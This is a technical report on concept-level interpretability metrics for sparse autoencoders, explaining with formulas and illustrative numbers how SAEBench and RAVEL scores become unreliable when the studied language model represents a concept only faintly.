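# When concept-level interpretability metrics stop being meaningful: how scores depend on the capability of the model studied

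## What is a concept-level evaluation, and what does it assume about the model?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers often search those numbers for human concepts, such as the profession of a person in a text or the first letter of a word. To test a tool for finding concepts, they choose some concepts in advance, collect texts labeled for them, and measure how well the tool recovers the labels from the model's internal numbers. This score is a concept-level metric.

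Such scores are hard to interpret when the model is weak. Suppose a researcher tests a new tool on a language model with 160 million parameters, because small models need less compute, and gets a bad score for professions. The tool may be poor, or it may be fine and the model may have nothing inside it that corresponds to a profession. The researcher can't tell which from the score alone. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for one family of tools, when their concept-level metrics behaved differently on a small model and a larger one. They wrote that these metrics "assume robust representation of concepts like spelling, professions, and demographics", and that such concepts are probably weaker in smaller models.

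### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Most language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes an input. In Gemma-2-2B, which has roughly two billion parameters, the residual stream holds 2,304 activations at each position. The studied model is the one whose activations a researcher is trying to interpret.

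The running example below is the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019), which contains 397,340 short online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched web text for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, kept the title as the label, and hid that first sentence from the classifier. In their illustration, Nancy Lee is a registered nurse. The classifier has to predict *nurse* from the rest of her biography, which covers her graduation from Lehigh University and her years of experience in weight loss surgery, patient support, education and diabetes. De-Arteaga and colleagues wanted to study gender bias in hiring software, but interpretability researchers have since adopted the dataset for their own tests.

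The simplest way to look for professions inside a model is a probe. The researcher runs the biographies through the studied model, saves the activations at one layer, averages them over each text, and fits a simple classifier that predicts *nurse* or *not nurse* from the averages. The classifier is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each averaged activation by a weight, adds up the products, and compares the sum with a threshold. Fitting it does not change the studied model. The full-activation probe accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on biographies not used in the fitting, when it uses all of the layer's activations.

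A probe needs labels before it can find anything. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second, much smaller network that learns to rewrite the studied model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large dictionary. In its basic form, with *x* for the activations, it has two steps:

h = ReLU(E·x + b)  (encoder)

x̂ = D·h + c  (decoder)

The encoder turns the activations into a long list *h*, and the ReLU function sets every negative entry to zero. Each entry of *h* is a latent. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activations, so each column of the matrix *D* is a direction that one latent contributes when it is active. Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to make this quantity small:

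‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The other term penalizes the total activity of the latents, weighted by the constant λ. This penalty keeps most latents at zero on most inputs, which is why the autoencoder is called sparse. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, with 20 to 1,000 active at once. Many later designs change the activation function or the penalty but keep the encoder, decoder and dictionary.

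This training doesn't use profession labels, so the researcher has to check afterwards whether any latent responds to nurses. A common method is sparse probing. For each profession, the researcher picks the latent whose average activity differs most between biographies with and without the label, fits a probe on that latent alone (or on the top two or five), and reports the accuracy. High accuracy for nurses means that the dictionary contains something close to a nurse latent.

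### Three links behind one score

That accuracy depends on the labels, the studied model and the tool, and a fault in any of them can lower it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, made a similar point about probes in general, that measured performance depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and that model's training data. Papers tend to report performance as though it depended on only one of these.

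Each biography's label records the profession claimed in its first sentence, but the remaining text may contain little evidence of it. Someone who studied chemistry and lives in Leeds could be a professor or a teacher, so even a perfect reader would score below 100%. Scores can also be misleadingly high, because words like "patient" and "surgery" are strong clues by themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one of their classifiers only on the list of words in each biography, without a language model, and considered it a good baseline. A probe can therefore do fairly well on professions even if the studied model has done little more than preserve the words in the text.

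Even when the labels are good, the score behaves roughly like the share of information about a person's profession that the model's activations contain, multiplied by the share of that information that the tool isolates. If the model's share is 0.9 and the tool's is 0.5, the score is 0.45. It is also 0.45 if the model's share is 0.5 and the tool's is 0.9. (These figures are illustrative, and no actual metric multiplies in this way.) Anyone who reads the score as a grade for the tool would rate the two tools equally, even though the second isolates much more of the information available to it.

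Part of this can be proved, because the encoder computes the latents from the activations alone. However much the tool improves, the latents cannot carry more information about the profession than the activations do. This limit does not apply to the accuracy of a linear probe, because the ReLU step can expose a pattern that a linear probe on the raw activations would miss. A probe on the latents may therefore occasionally outperform the full-activation probe, so the full-activation probe serves as a reference point rather than a strict ceiling.

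If two tools read the same layer of the same model, the model's share is the same for both, and the better tool should still score higher. In a March 2025 update to the web post that accompanies the suite, Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of their metrics are meant for this kind of comparison, between different SAEs on one model. But the comparison becomes uninformative when the model's share is close to zero. Every tool then scores near the bottom whatever its quality, which statisticians call a floor effect, and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

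One of the suite's metrics has a partial safeguard. It checks whether a latent for, say, "starts with S" responds to every word that starts with S, but it counts a failure only on words where a probe on the model's own activations identifies the letter correctly. Karvonen and colleagues write that it would be "unfair" to expect the latents to detect a letter that the probe cannot.

### What "the model represents the concept" can mean

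This report has so far used "represents" without defining it. In machine learning the word often has no specific meaning. Harding notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that practitioners use it for any internal state of a network. Concept-level metrics need a stronger definition, but the word is used for at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that the concept is *readable*, meaning that a probe can predict the label from the activations. Researchers conclude that the information is there if the probe does well, and that it is missing or not usable if the probe does badly. A probe's success doesn't show how the information is laid out, and the probe may need all 2,304 numbers to predict the label.

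A stronger claim is that the concept is *concentrated*, meaning that it lies along one or a few directions in the activations. Sparse probing on a single latent tests for this, and a model can fail the test even when the concept is perfectly readable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the example of "is the letter L", which a model might represent as two features, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. No single direction would then match the human label, even though nothing is wrong with the model or the tool. An SAE can also split a concept that the model represents along a single direction. Karvonen and colleagues describe latents for "starts with S" that respond to 95% of the right words but miss an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents respond to those words instead. Concentration in the latents therefore depends on the SAE as well as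 the model, unlike concentration in the activations, which depends only on the model.

The last claim is that the model *uses* the concept, so that its output would change in a fitting way if the information in the activations changed. Philosophers usually mean this by representation. Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if it can in principle get the property wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, sets out four conditions: the internal state carries the information, the system can exploit it, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at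 the factory that printed it. Nobody uses that information to navigate, so the map does not represent the ink.

Experiments also show a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recovered a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, about equally well whether or not the model's training task required it. So a good probe result for professions would not show that the studied model relies on professions when it continues a biography.

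The distinction matters for a weak model because the model may fall short in any of these ways. Professions might not be readable from its activations, or they might be readable but spread across hundreds of directions, or they might be encoded in a few directions that the model doesn't use to produce its output. Sparse probing would give a low score in the first two cases and possibly a high one in the third. An evaluation that edits the activations and measures how the output changes would give a low score in all three.

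### Capability, size and the judge model

A model's capability is what it can do on a given task, and researchers measure it by giving the model that task. Capability usually rises with the number of parameters, but it also depends on the training data. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a model likely cannot represent a concept that is absent from its training data. A large model trained only on computer code could easily do worse on professions than a small one trained on web pages. The same model can also be capable on one task and weak on another. Karvonen and colleagues rely on Gemma-2-2B, the larger of the two main models in SAEBench, for professions and spelling, but when they wanted to test knowledge removal, they found that it performed well enough on only one of the existing test sets.

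A model's behaviour is also imperfect evidence of what it represents internally. Belinkov cites reports of mismatches between a probe's performance and the original model's. Yetman adds that someone holding a good map the wrong way round will get lost quite consistently but still has a map. A model that fails to name professions might likewise still represent them in a form that a probe can read.

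The score often depends on a model other than the one being studied. In an automated interpretability score, one language model reads texts on which a latent is active and writes a description of it ("mentions of hospital work"). A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of those predictions. These models are typically far stronger than the studied one. In the literature that Feldhus and Kopf survey, GPT-4 wrote descriptions for the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. Changing the judge can change the score even though the studied model stays the same, and Feldhus and Kopf warn that a high score may come from the judge's own skill at matching patterns. The effect is not always large. *C²R* (2026), a paper on a new way of training SAEs, compared scores from the judges GPT-5-mini and GPT-5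 and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.94, depending on the training method. This is decent agreement on which latents are interpretable, but it isn't evidence about whether the studied model has any particular concept.

Automated scores need no list of concepts, and reconstruction metrics need even less. The latter measure how closely x̂ matches x, or how much worse the studied model predicts the next token when x̂ replaces x. The kinds of metric differ accordingly in what they take for granted:

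| Kind of metric | What the researcher supplies | What it presupposes about the studied model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-level, scored on activations (sparse probing) | Texts with concept labels | The concept is readable |
| Concept-level, scored on outputs (knowledge removal, changing a fact) | Questions or facts with known answers | The model can do the task, and uses the concept to do it |
| Reconstruction | Unlabelled text | Nothing about any concept |
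| Automated interpretability | Unlabelled text and a judge model | No particular concept, only patterns that a judge can put into words |

A metric that relies on fewer assumptions about the model provides less information. For example, an SAE can reconstruct a model's activations almost perfectly even if the model doesn't represent professions at all, and the good reconstruction score would be correct.

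### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Chanin tested reliability by running the SAEBench evaluations five times on a single SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. Sparse probing with five latents averaged 0.852, with a standard deviation of only 0.003. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting the latents for one profession lowers the accuracy of that profession's probe but not the others. With 50 latents deleted, it averaged 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021, nearly a quarter of the average.

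The problem is worse for automated interpretability. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the SAE's design did, both on Pythia-160M and on the larger Apertus-8B. They say that they studied reliability, which they regard as a precondition for validity, but not validity itself.

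Repeatability is only a precondition for a valid metric because, as Chanin observes, an arbitrary function of the latents could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Targeted probe perturbation with 500 latents deleted varied by less than 3% between seeds, but its value fell as the SAEs were trained longer. Chanin also built artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that he could tell how good each SAE really was. Another SAEBench metric, which scores the removal of an unwanted cue such as gender from a profession classifier, ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Similarly, in vision research, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that, of the metrics they evaluated, only their own two could reliably tell a trained SAE from an untrained one.

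The studied model's capability affects whether a score is valid, and repeating the evaluation will not reveal the problem. If Pythia-160M has no usable trace of professions, five runs of sparse probing may well return nearly identical low scores, and the researcher from the opening example would become more confident that the tool is bad. Chanin's validity tests do not show how validity changes with the model, because they used artificial activations, and his comparisons of SAEs over the course of training all used Gemma-2-2B. Finding out requires varying the model while keeping the tool and the labels fixed.

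## What happens to a score built on probes when the model barely has the concept?

Part of the answer follows from the metrics' formulas, without comparing different models. Karvonen and colleagues name four SAEBench metrics that depend on labeled concepts: sparse probing, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and feature absorption. All four fit a probe to the labels but use it for different purposes, so a concept the model barely has affects each score differently.

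### Sparse probing

Sparse probing in SAEBench consists of 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. Besides professions, the tasks cover the language of a document, the programming language of a piece of code, the topic of a news article, and the product category and sentiment of Amazon reviews. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off at 128 tokens. The encoder computes the latents at every token, and the researcher averages each one over the text before picking those with the largest mean difference:

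Δᵢ = (average of latent *i* on texts with the label) − (average on texts without it)

The probe on these latents is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. Karvonen and colleagues focus on the results for a single latent.

They used the mean difference to select latents because it is quick and because earlier work found it about as good as more complicated rules. But it doesn't correct for how much a latent's activity varies from text to text, and this matters more when the concept is faint. In an invented example, latent A averages 5.0 on biographies of nurses and 4.6 on the others, with a standard deviation of 2, so a classifier that used A alone would be right about 54% of the time. Latent B averages 0.3 on nurses and is almost always zero elsewhere, which makes it a much better classifier. The rule picks A, because 0.4 is larger than 0.3. In a model that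 represents nurses strongly, B might average 3.0 on nurses, and the rule would pick it. So a faint concept can lower the score through the selection step, even if the dictionary contains a good latent for it.

If the full-activation probe only reaches 0.70, 0.68 from a single latent is a good result for the tool. The full-activation probe usually does better than the latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared probes and latents on the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, and none of the SAEs matched the probe.

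The latents sometimes win because of the order of operations, as well as the ReLU step. The full-activation probe receives activations already averaged over the text, while the encoder processes each token separately and its outputs are averaged afterwards. Suppose a layer has one activation and each text has 100 tokens. In biographies of nurses, the activation is typically 5 at one telling token. At all other tokens, and throughout the other biographies, it is typically 0. Random variation with a standard deviation of 1 affects every token. Averaging shrinks the 5 to 0.05 but the standard deviation only to 0.1, so a probe on the average is right about 60% of the time. A latent that stays at zero until the activation exceeds 4 would be active in 84% of the nurse biographies and almost none of the others, so a probe on that latent would be right about 92% of the time. Overfitting can also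 put the full probe at a disadvantage, because on Gemma-2-2B it has 2,304 weights to fit from 4,000 texts, while the sparse probe has at most five.

Sparse probing also has a floor, well above the 0.50 that guessing gives when half the test texts carry the label. When Chanin replaced a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one that had random weights and about the same number of active latents, accuracy with five latents on a reduced set of tasks fell only from 0.858 to 0.744. Presumably a few of the 16,000 or so random directions line up slightly with each label by chance, and the selection step picks them out. A score of 0.74 may therefore look like evidence of a weak but real nurse latent even when the dictionary has learned nothing.

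Scores from a weak model bunch together just above this floor. For an illustration, put the floor at 0.65, which is what Karvonen and colleagues got on Gemma-2-2B by probing individual entries of the residual stream instead of latents. Say that a mediocre tool covers half of the distance between the floor and the full-activation accuracy, and a good tool covers 80% of it:

| Full-activation accuracy | Mediocre tool | Good tool | Difference |
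|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (strong model) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 (weak model) | 0.675 | 0.69 | 0.015 |

The gap in quality between the tools is the same in both rows, but a researcher would probably miss it on the weak model. Chanin calculates that scores from two single runs with one latent must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. Even on Gemma-2-2B, most of the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues tested scored within a narrow range.

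Averaging over the 35 tasks can hide the problem. A small model may distinguish French from German well but barely represent professions. Its average score would then fall only moderately, and most of the remaining differences between tools would come from the language tasks.

### Spurious correlation removal

Sparse probing tests only whether latents can detect a concept. It doesn't use the decoder, and when Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions, the score barely changed (0.857 instead of 0.858). Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether deleting latents removes a concept, so it depends heavily on the decoder. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SCR in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* by automating SHIFT, an earlier method in which a person looks through the latents that influence a classifier and deletes those that seem irrelevant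 to its task.

With professors and nurses, the procedure in SAEBench is as follows:

1. The researcher builds a biased set of biographies that contains only male professors and female nurses, and trains a linear probe on it. Either profession or gender predicts the label perfectly here, so the probe usually ends up using both.
2. The researcher trains another probe to predict gender alone, and uses it to find the latents most closely tied to gender.
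3. The researcher sets those latents to zero, which is called ablation.
4. The researcher tests the biased probe on a balanced set, which contains all four combinations of profession and gender.

If the deleted latents encoded gender and little else, the biased probe should have to rely on profession, and its accuracy on professions should rise.

Ablation changes the activations in a simple way. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly, so the software adds the reconstruction error back after zeroing the latents. The edited activations are then the originals minus what the deleted latents contributed:

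x′ = x − Σ hᵢdᵢ

The sum runs over the deleted latents, with *hᵢ* for the activity of latent *i* and *dᵢ* for its direction in the decoder. A linear probe with weights *P* adds up products, so deleting latent *i* lowers the probe's output by hᵢ(dᵢ · P). This also explains how the software ranks the latents. The attribution score of a latent is its effect on the probe per unit of activity, multiplied by how much its average activity differs between texts with and without the label:

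Iᵢ = (dᵢ · P) × (average activity with the label − average activity without it)

The ranking can therefore be no better than the gender probe. If the studied model barely represents gender, *P* points in a mostly arbitrary direction, and the top-ranked latents have no particular connection with gender.

The final score puts the improvement on a scale from the biased probe to the best available one:

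S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

All three accuracies are for predicting profession on the balanced set. A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on profession. A score of 0 means that the ablation did not improve the biased probe's accuracy, and a score of 1 means that it raised that accuracy to A_oracle.

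Karvonen and colleagues introduced this scaling to allow fair comparison across models. The following example, with invented numbers, shows where it fails:

| | A_base | A_oracle | A_abl | Gain in accuracy | Score | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.40 | about 0.04 |
| Weak model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.40 | about 0.15 |

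Both models score 0.40. On a test set of 1,000 biographies, the size SAEBench uses, the ablation corrected a net 140 of the strong model's answers and 40 of the weak model's. The equal scores are defensible because the tool recovered 40% of the improvement possible for each model. But the weak model's score is less certain. If base and oracle are held fixed, the standard error of A_abl is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 1000) = 0.014 for the strong model and √(0.64 × 0.36 / 1000) = 0.015 for the weak one. The formula divides these errors by 0.35 and 0.10 respectively, so the standard errors of the scores are 0.04 and 0.15.

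The 95% interval for the strong model runs from about 0.32 to 0.48. For the weak model it runs from 0.10 to 0.70, which covers nearly every result a researcher might want to distinguish. The weak model would need about 14,700 test biographies to match the strong model's precision. These figures are approximate because the base and oracle accuracies also have sampling errors, and because all three accuracies come from the same biographies, so some of the errors cancel. Errors in the denominator also matter more when it is small. With a base of 0.60 and an oracle of 0.61, ten more correct answers after ablation would move the score from 0 to 1, and if the oracle came out slightly below the base by chance, the score's sign would reverse.

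SAEBench's SCR score averages over eight pairs of classes, four of professions and four of product categories. Averaging reduces noise if the pairs are about equally noisy, but a plain average gives a pair with a gap of 0.02 between base and oracle the same weight as one with a gap of 0.35. One pair that the model hardly distinguishes can therefore account for most of the variation in the score.

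### When the weak and strong models get opposite tasks

SCR also depends on the studied model in another way, which has been measured. The biased probe can use profession or gender, and it mostly uses whichever is easier to read from the model. In the 2024 paper, Karvonen and colleagues found that the probe relied mostly on gender in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and mostly on profession in Gemma-2-2B. If a probe already predicts profession well, there is little gender bias to remove. They therefore reversed the task for Gemma-2-2B, deleting profession latents to improve the classification of gender. The table gives the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data before ablation and after the best ablation by any of their SAEs.

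| Studied model | Classes | Latents deleted | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor / nurse | Gender | 0.77 → 0.52 | 0.72 → 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect / journalist | Gender | 0.86 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor / nurse | Profession | 0.64 → 0.83 | 0.86 → 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect / journalist | Profession | 0.69 → 0.94 | 0.80 → 0.55 |

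The starting accuracies in each row add up to almost exactly 1.5, the maximum possible. In half of the balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer, so a probe can be right about both. In the other half, such as male nurses and female professors, they conflict, so any answer is right about one and wrong about the other. A sum this close to 1.5 means the probe makes almost no mistakes when gender and profession agree. The models differ in the conflicting half. For professors and nurses, the figures imply that the probe followed profession in about 45% of the conflicting biographies on Pythia-70M and 72% on Gemma-2-2B.

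So an SCR score from this paper measures the removal of gender on one model and of profession on the other. Comparing the scores across models would confuse SAE quality with the difficulty of two different edits. The probe's training settings also affect what the score measures. On Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues could reduce the probe's accuracy on gender to below 55% by training it in larger batches, and a high learning rate made the balance between gender and profession vary.

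They partly guarded against a probe that relies mostly on one cue by choosing class pairs for which the biased probe reached at least 0.6 on both. This in effect tests the studied model's capability, so a pair that passes on one model may fail on another.

The table also gives a reason not to assume that small models lack concepts of professions. After the gender latents were removed, the probe on Pythia-70M distinguished professors from nurses with 91% accuracy, and architects from journalists with 88%. These are easy contrasts, and the words in a biography may be enough to draw them, but the denominator of the SCR score would not be small for these pairs. Probes on Pythia-70M did poorly at identifying product categories in the Amazon reviews, so for this model Karvonen and colleagues left out that dataset, which made up half of the evaluation.

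### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that a researcher can deliberately confound. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper, works with any set of classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories.

For each class *j*, the researcher fits a probe and records its accuracy, *A_j*. Then the researcher goes through the classes again, and for each class *i* ablates the latents that contribute most to recognizing it. After each ablation the researcher tests all the probes, and *A_i,j* is the accuracy of the probe for class *j* when the latents for class *i* are zero. Five professions give 25 such accuracies. In five of them, the ablation targets the probe's own profession, and in the other 20 it targets a different one. Karvonen and colleagues print the score as:

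S = mean over i = j of (A_i,j − A_j) − mean over i ≠ j of (A_i,j − A_j)

If the dictionary has separate latents for dentists, deleting them should ruin the dentist probe and leave the attorney probe alone. If each probe falls from 0.92 to 0.62 when the ablation targets its own profession, and from 0.92 to 0.90 when it targets another, the formula as printed gives −0.30 − (−0.02) = −0.28. A successful ablation therefore gets a negative score, although the text describes high scores as good. Chanin describes the score as the drop in the targeted probe minus the average drop in the others, which gives +0.28. The results Karvonen and colleagues released are positive, so the software must compute the score as Chanin describes it.

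Averaging keeps a crude tool from looking selective merely because the model represents some classes better than others. Suppose each probe drops by the same amount whichever profession the tool targets. The average drop is then the same for i = j and i ≠ j, so the score is exactly zero, even if the dentist probe started at 0.95 and the architect probe at 0.55.

Low starting accuracy can limit a selective tool's score, though, because TPP measures how much accuracy a probe loses. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a probe that has lost its evidence ends up near 0.50, for example because it labels every text "not a dentist". A probe that starts at 0.95 can therefore fall by about 0.45, while one that starts at 0.60 can fall by only about 0.10. A tool that removes 80% of the accuracy above chance, without affecting the other probes, would score 0.36 on the strong model and 0.08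 on the weak one.

One could correct for this by dividing each drop by *A_j* − 0.50. Both models would then score 0.80, but this would introduce SCR's problem with small denominators. An error of one percentage point in the drop would change the corrected score by about 0.02 for the strong model and 0.10 for the weak one.

This limit may not matter much in practice, because real scores are often far below it. On one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin measured an average TPP of 0.045 with 20 latents deleted, the number that SAEBench emphasizes, and 0.345 with 500. At 20 latents, a weak model with a maximum of 0.10 could still have reached that score. A weak probe might even be easier to damage. If a model has many overlapping clues that someone is a dentist, the probe can stay accurate after 20 latents are deleted, whereas a probe with little evidence may put many biographies close to its threshold,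 where a small change reverses the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights than on the trained version, and they warn against comparing the metric across models. A low starting accuracy therefore lowers the maximum score, but not necessarily the observed one.

### Feature absorption

The fourth metric detects a particular flaw in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues discovered this flaw with a spelling task. Each prompt gave the first letters of two words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and left the first letter of a third word, such as "dog", blank. They saved the activations at the third word, using each word in the model's vocabulary in turn. They then fitted a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest.

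One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a latent that seemed to represent "starts with S". It responded to most words starting with S, but not to "short". The model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly, so the information was in the activations. Another latent, which responded to "short" in any capitalization, was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was about five times as active on this word, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it had a large effect on the model's spelling of "short", but this effect disappeared when the part of the latent along the probe's direction was removed first.

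They call this feature absorption and trace it to the sparsity penalty. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so separate latents for "short" and "starts with S" would both be active each time. If the dictionary stores some of the S direction inside the "short" latent, only that latent needs to be active, and the reconstruction is just as good. They proved that this lowers the training loss whenever one feature always comes with a more general one, and they reproduced it in a toy model with four known features.

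To measure absorption, SAEBench uses the direction of the probe, *p*, as the ground truth for a letter. The projection x · p shows how much "starts with S" there is in the activations at a given word, and each latent contributes hᵢ(dᵢ · p) to the reconstruction of it. The researcher uses sparse probing to identify the main latents for the letter, possibly several if the letter is split between capital and lowercase. For each test word where the main latents contribute less than the full projection, the score is:

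absorption = C_other / (C_other + C_main)

Here C_main is the contribution of the main latents, and C_other is the contribution of the other latents that point the same way as the probe. If the main latents contribute 0.5 on the word "short" and the others contribute 1.5, the absorption is 0.75. The researcher averages absorption over words and reports one minus the average, so a high score means little absorption.

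The software only scores words that the probe classifies correctly. The original version by Chanin and colleagues has the same rule, and defines the absorption rate as the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with a given letter that the probe recognizes. This rule is fair to the tool, but it can hide how few words a weak model's score covers. Suppose 1,000 test words start with S, and the probe recognizes 970 of them in a strong model and 300 in a weak one. Each score is an average over only the recognized words, so the weak model's score leaves out 700 words, and a reader who sees only the final score can't tell.

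The 300 remaining words are probably the easier ones, such as common words whose spelling the model has had many chances to learn, rather than a random sample. But words that are easy for the probe aren't necessarily easy for the SAE. Absorption needs a more specific latent, like the one for "short", and a dictionary is more likely to have one for a common word than for a rare one. The weak model could therefore make the same kind of SAE look better or worse, depending on which effect is larger.

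A poor probe could also affect the score for the words that are kept. Karvonen and colleagues list settings under which any latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts toward C_other. If the probe's direction is only loosely related to the letter, many unrelated latents will overlap with it slightly by chance, and their combined contributions will be counted as absorption. The dictionary would then score worse because of the model's poor spelling.

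The original absorption metric required the model to use first-letter information as well as contain it. Chanin and colleagues counted a case only if ablating the absorbing latent clearly affected the model's choice of letter. This restricted the measurement to the first 17 or so layers of Gemma-2-2B, because in later layers the model has already moved the letter information to the position where it will write its answer. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the ablation test to cover all layers, so their version can score a model that encodes first letters but never uses them to spell. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Comparing those models' absorption rates with Gemma-2-2B's would require knowing how many words each model's probe got right.

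### Lower scores, larger errors and missing cases

A faint concept lowers the score in sparse probing, and it lowers the highest possible score in TPP. It magnifies the noise in SCR, while in feature absorption the affected words simply drop out of the average. The drop in sparse probing is the easiest to notice, though also the easiest to blame on the tool. In each case, an intermediate result that the researcher has to compute anyway, or can get by fitting one more probe, would show what has happened:

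| Metric | Effect of a faint concept | Result that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Scores fall and bunch together near the floor | Full-activation probe accuracy |
| TPP | The largest possible drop shrinks | Accuracy of each probe before ablation |
| SCR | A small denominator magnifies sampling error | Gap between oracle and base accuracy |
| Feature absorption | Words leave the average | Number of words the probe classifies correctly |

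Without those results, the metrics can easily contradict each other. On the same weak model, one SAE might get a poor sparse probing score, an excellent SCR score that does not hold up on a new test set, and an absorption score that looks normal.

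## What happens when the evaluation needs the model to know a fact or change its output?

Sparse probing, SCR, TPP and SAEBench's absorption score all use a probe instead of the studied model's output, so they don't require the model to answer anything. Other evaluations edit the activations, run the rest of the model, and score the text it produces. These come closer to testing whether the model uses a concept, but they only work if the model could do the task before the edit.

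### Moving a fact from Tokyo to Paris

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test whether a tool can change one fact about something without disturbing the others. Their dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each city, for example, has a country, a continent, a language, a time zone, a latitude and a longitude. To test whether an SAE has separate latents for continents, the researcher does the following:

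1. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", which it should complete with "Europe", and on "Tokyo is a large city".
2. The researcher encodes the activations at the last token of each city's name into latents.
3. For the latents that seem to encode the continent, the researcher overwrites the Paris values with the Tokyo values, decodes the result and puts it back into the residual stream.
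4. The model completes the Paris prompt. If it now answers "Asia", the latents carry the continent.
5. The researcher makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak". The model should still answer "French". If it answers "Japanese", the latents carry the language as well.

The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer changes to the other city's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes. The final score is their plain average:

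Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

A tool that moves the continent in 70% of cases and leaves the other attributes intact in 90% scores 0.80.

Reading the model's answers can test some knowledge that is hard to test with a probe. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from Llama2-7B to predict the past tense of verbs. The probes' accuracy was 0.00 on verbs absent from their training data, but the model itself completed the verb prompts correctly about 95% of the time. The probes failed because nearly every verb has its own past tense, so the right label had never occurred in their training. A researcher who relied on the probes would wrongly conclude that the model lacked the information.

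### Choosing facts the model already knows

If a model doesn't know that Tokyo is in Asia, no swap can make it place Paris there. Huang and colleagues therefore tested tools mainly on facts that the model gets right. For each type of entity, they kept the entities and prompt templates with the highest accuracy, including 800 of 3,552 cities and 90 of 150 city templates. After this selection, Llama2-7B's average accuracy ranged from 94.3% to 97.1%, depending on the type.

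Karvonen and colleagues use the same approach in SAEBench, with cities and Nobel laureates. They run the studied model on all the prompts and keep the 500 entities and 90 templates with the highest accuracy. But this ranking doesn't require a minimum accuracy, so if a model knows only 300 of the 928 laureates, the top 500 will include 200 that it doesn't know, and the evaluation will still run without a warning.

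Those 200 laureates change both the best score a tool can reach and the score of an edit that changes nothing. Suppose for simplicity that the model gets every fact about the 300 right and every fact about the others wrong. Even a perfect tool could then reach only 0.60 on Cause, because the model can't give a new answer it hasn't learned. The tool could also reach only 0.60 on Isolation, because an answer that was wrong before the swap can't stay correct. An edit that changes nothing would score about zero on Cause, but its Isolation score would equal the model's accuracy.

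| Studied model | Score if the edit changes nothing | Score of a perfect tool | Score of a tool 80% of the way between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all 500 entities | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Knows 300 of the 500 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The tool in the last column is equally good in both rows, but its score of 0.54 on the weak model is barely higher than the strong model's score with no edit.

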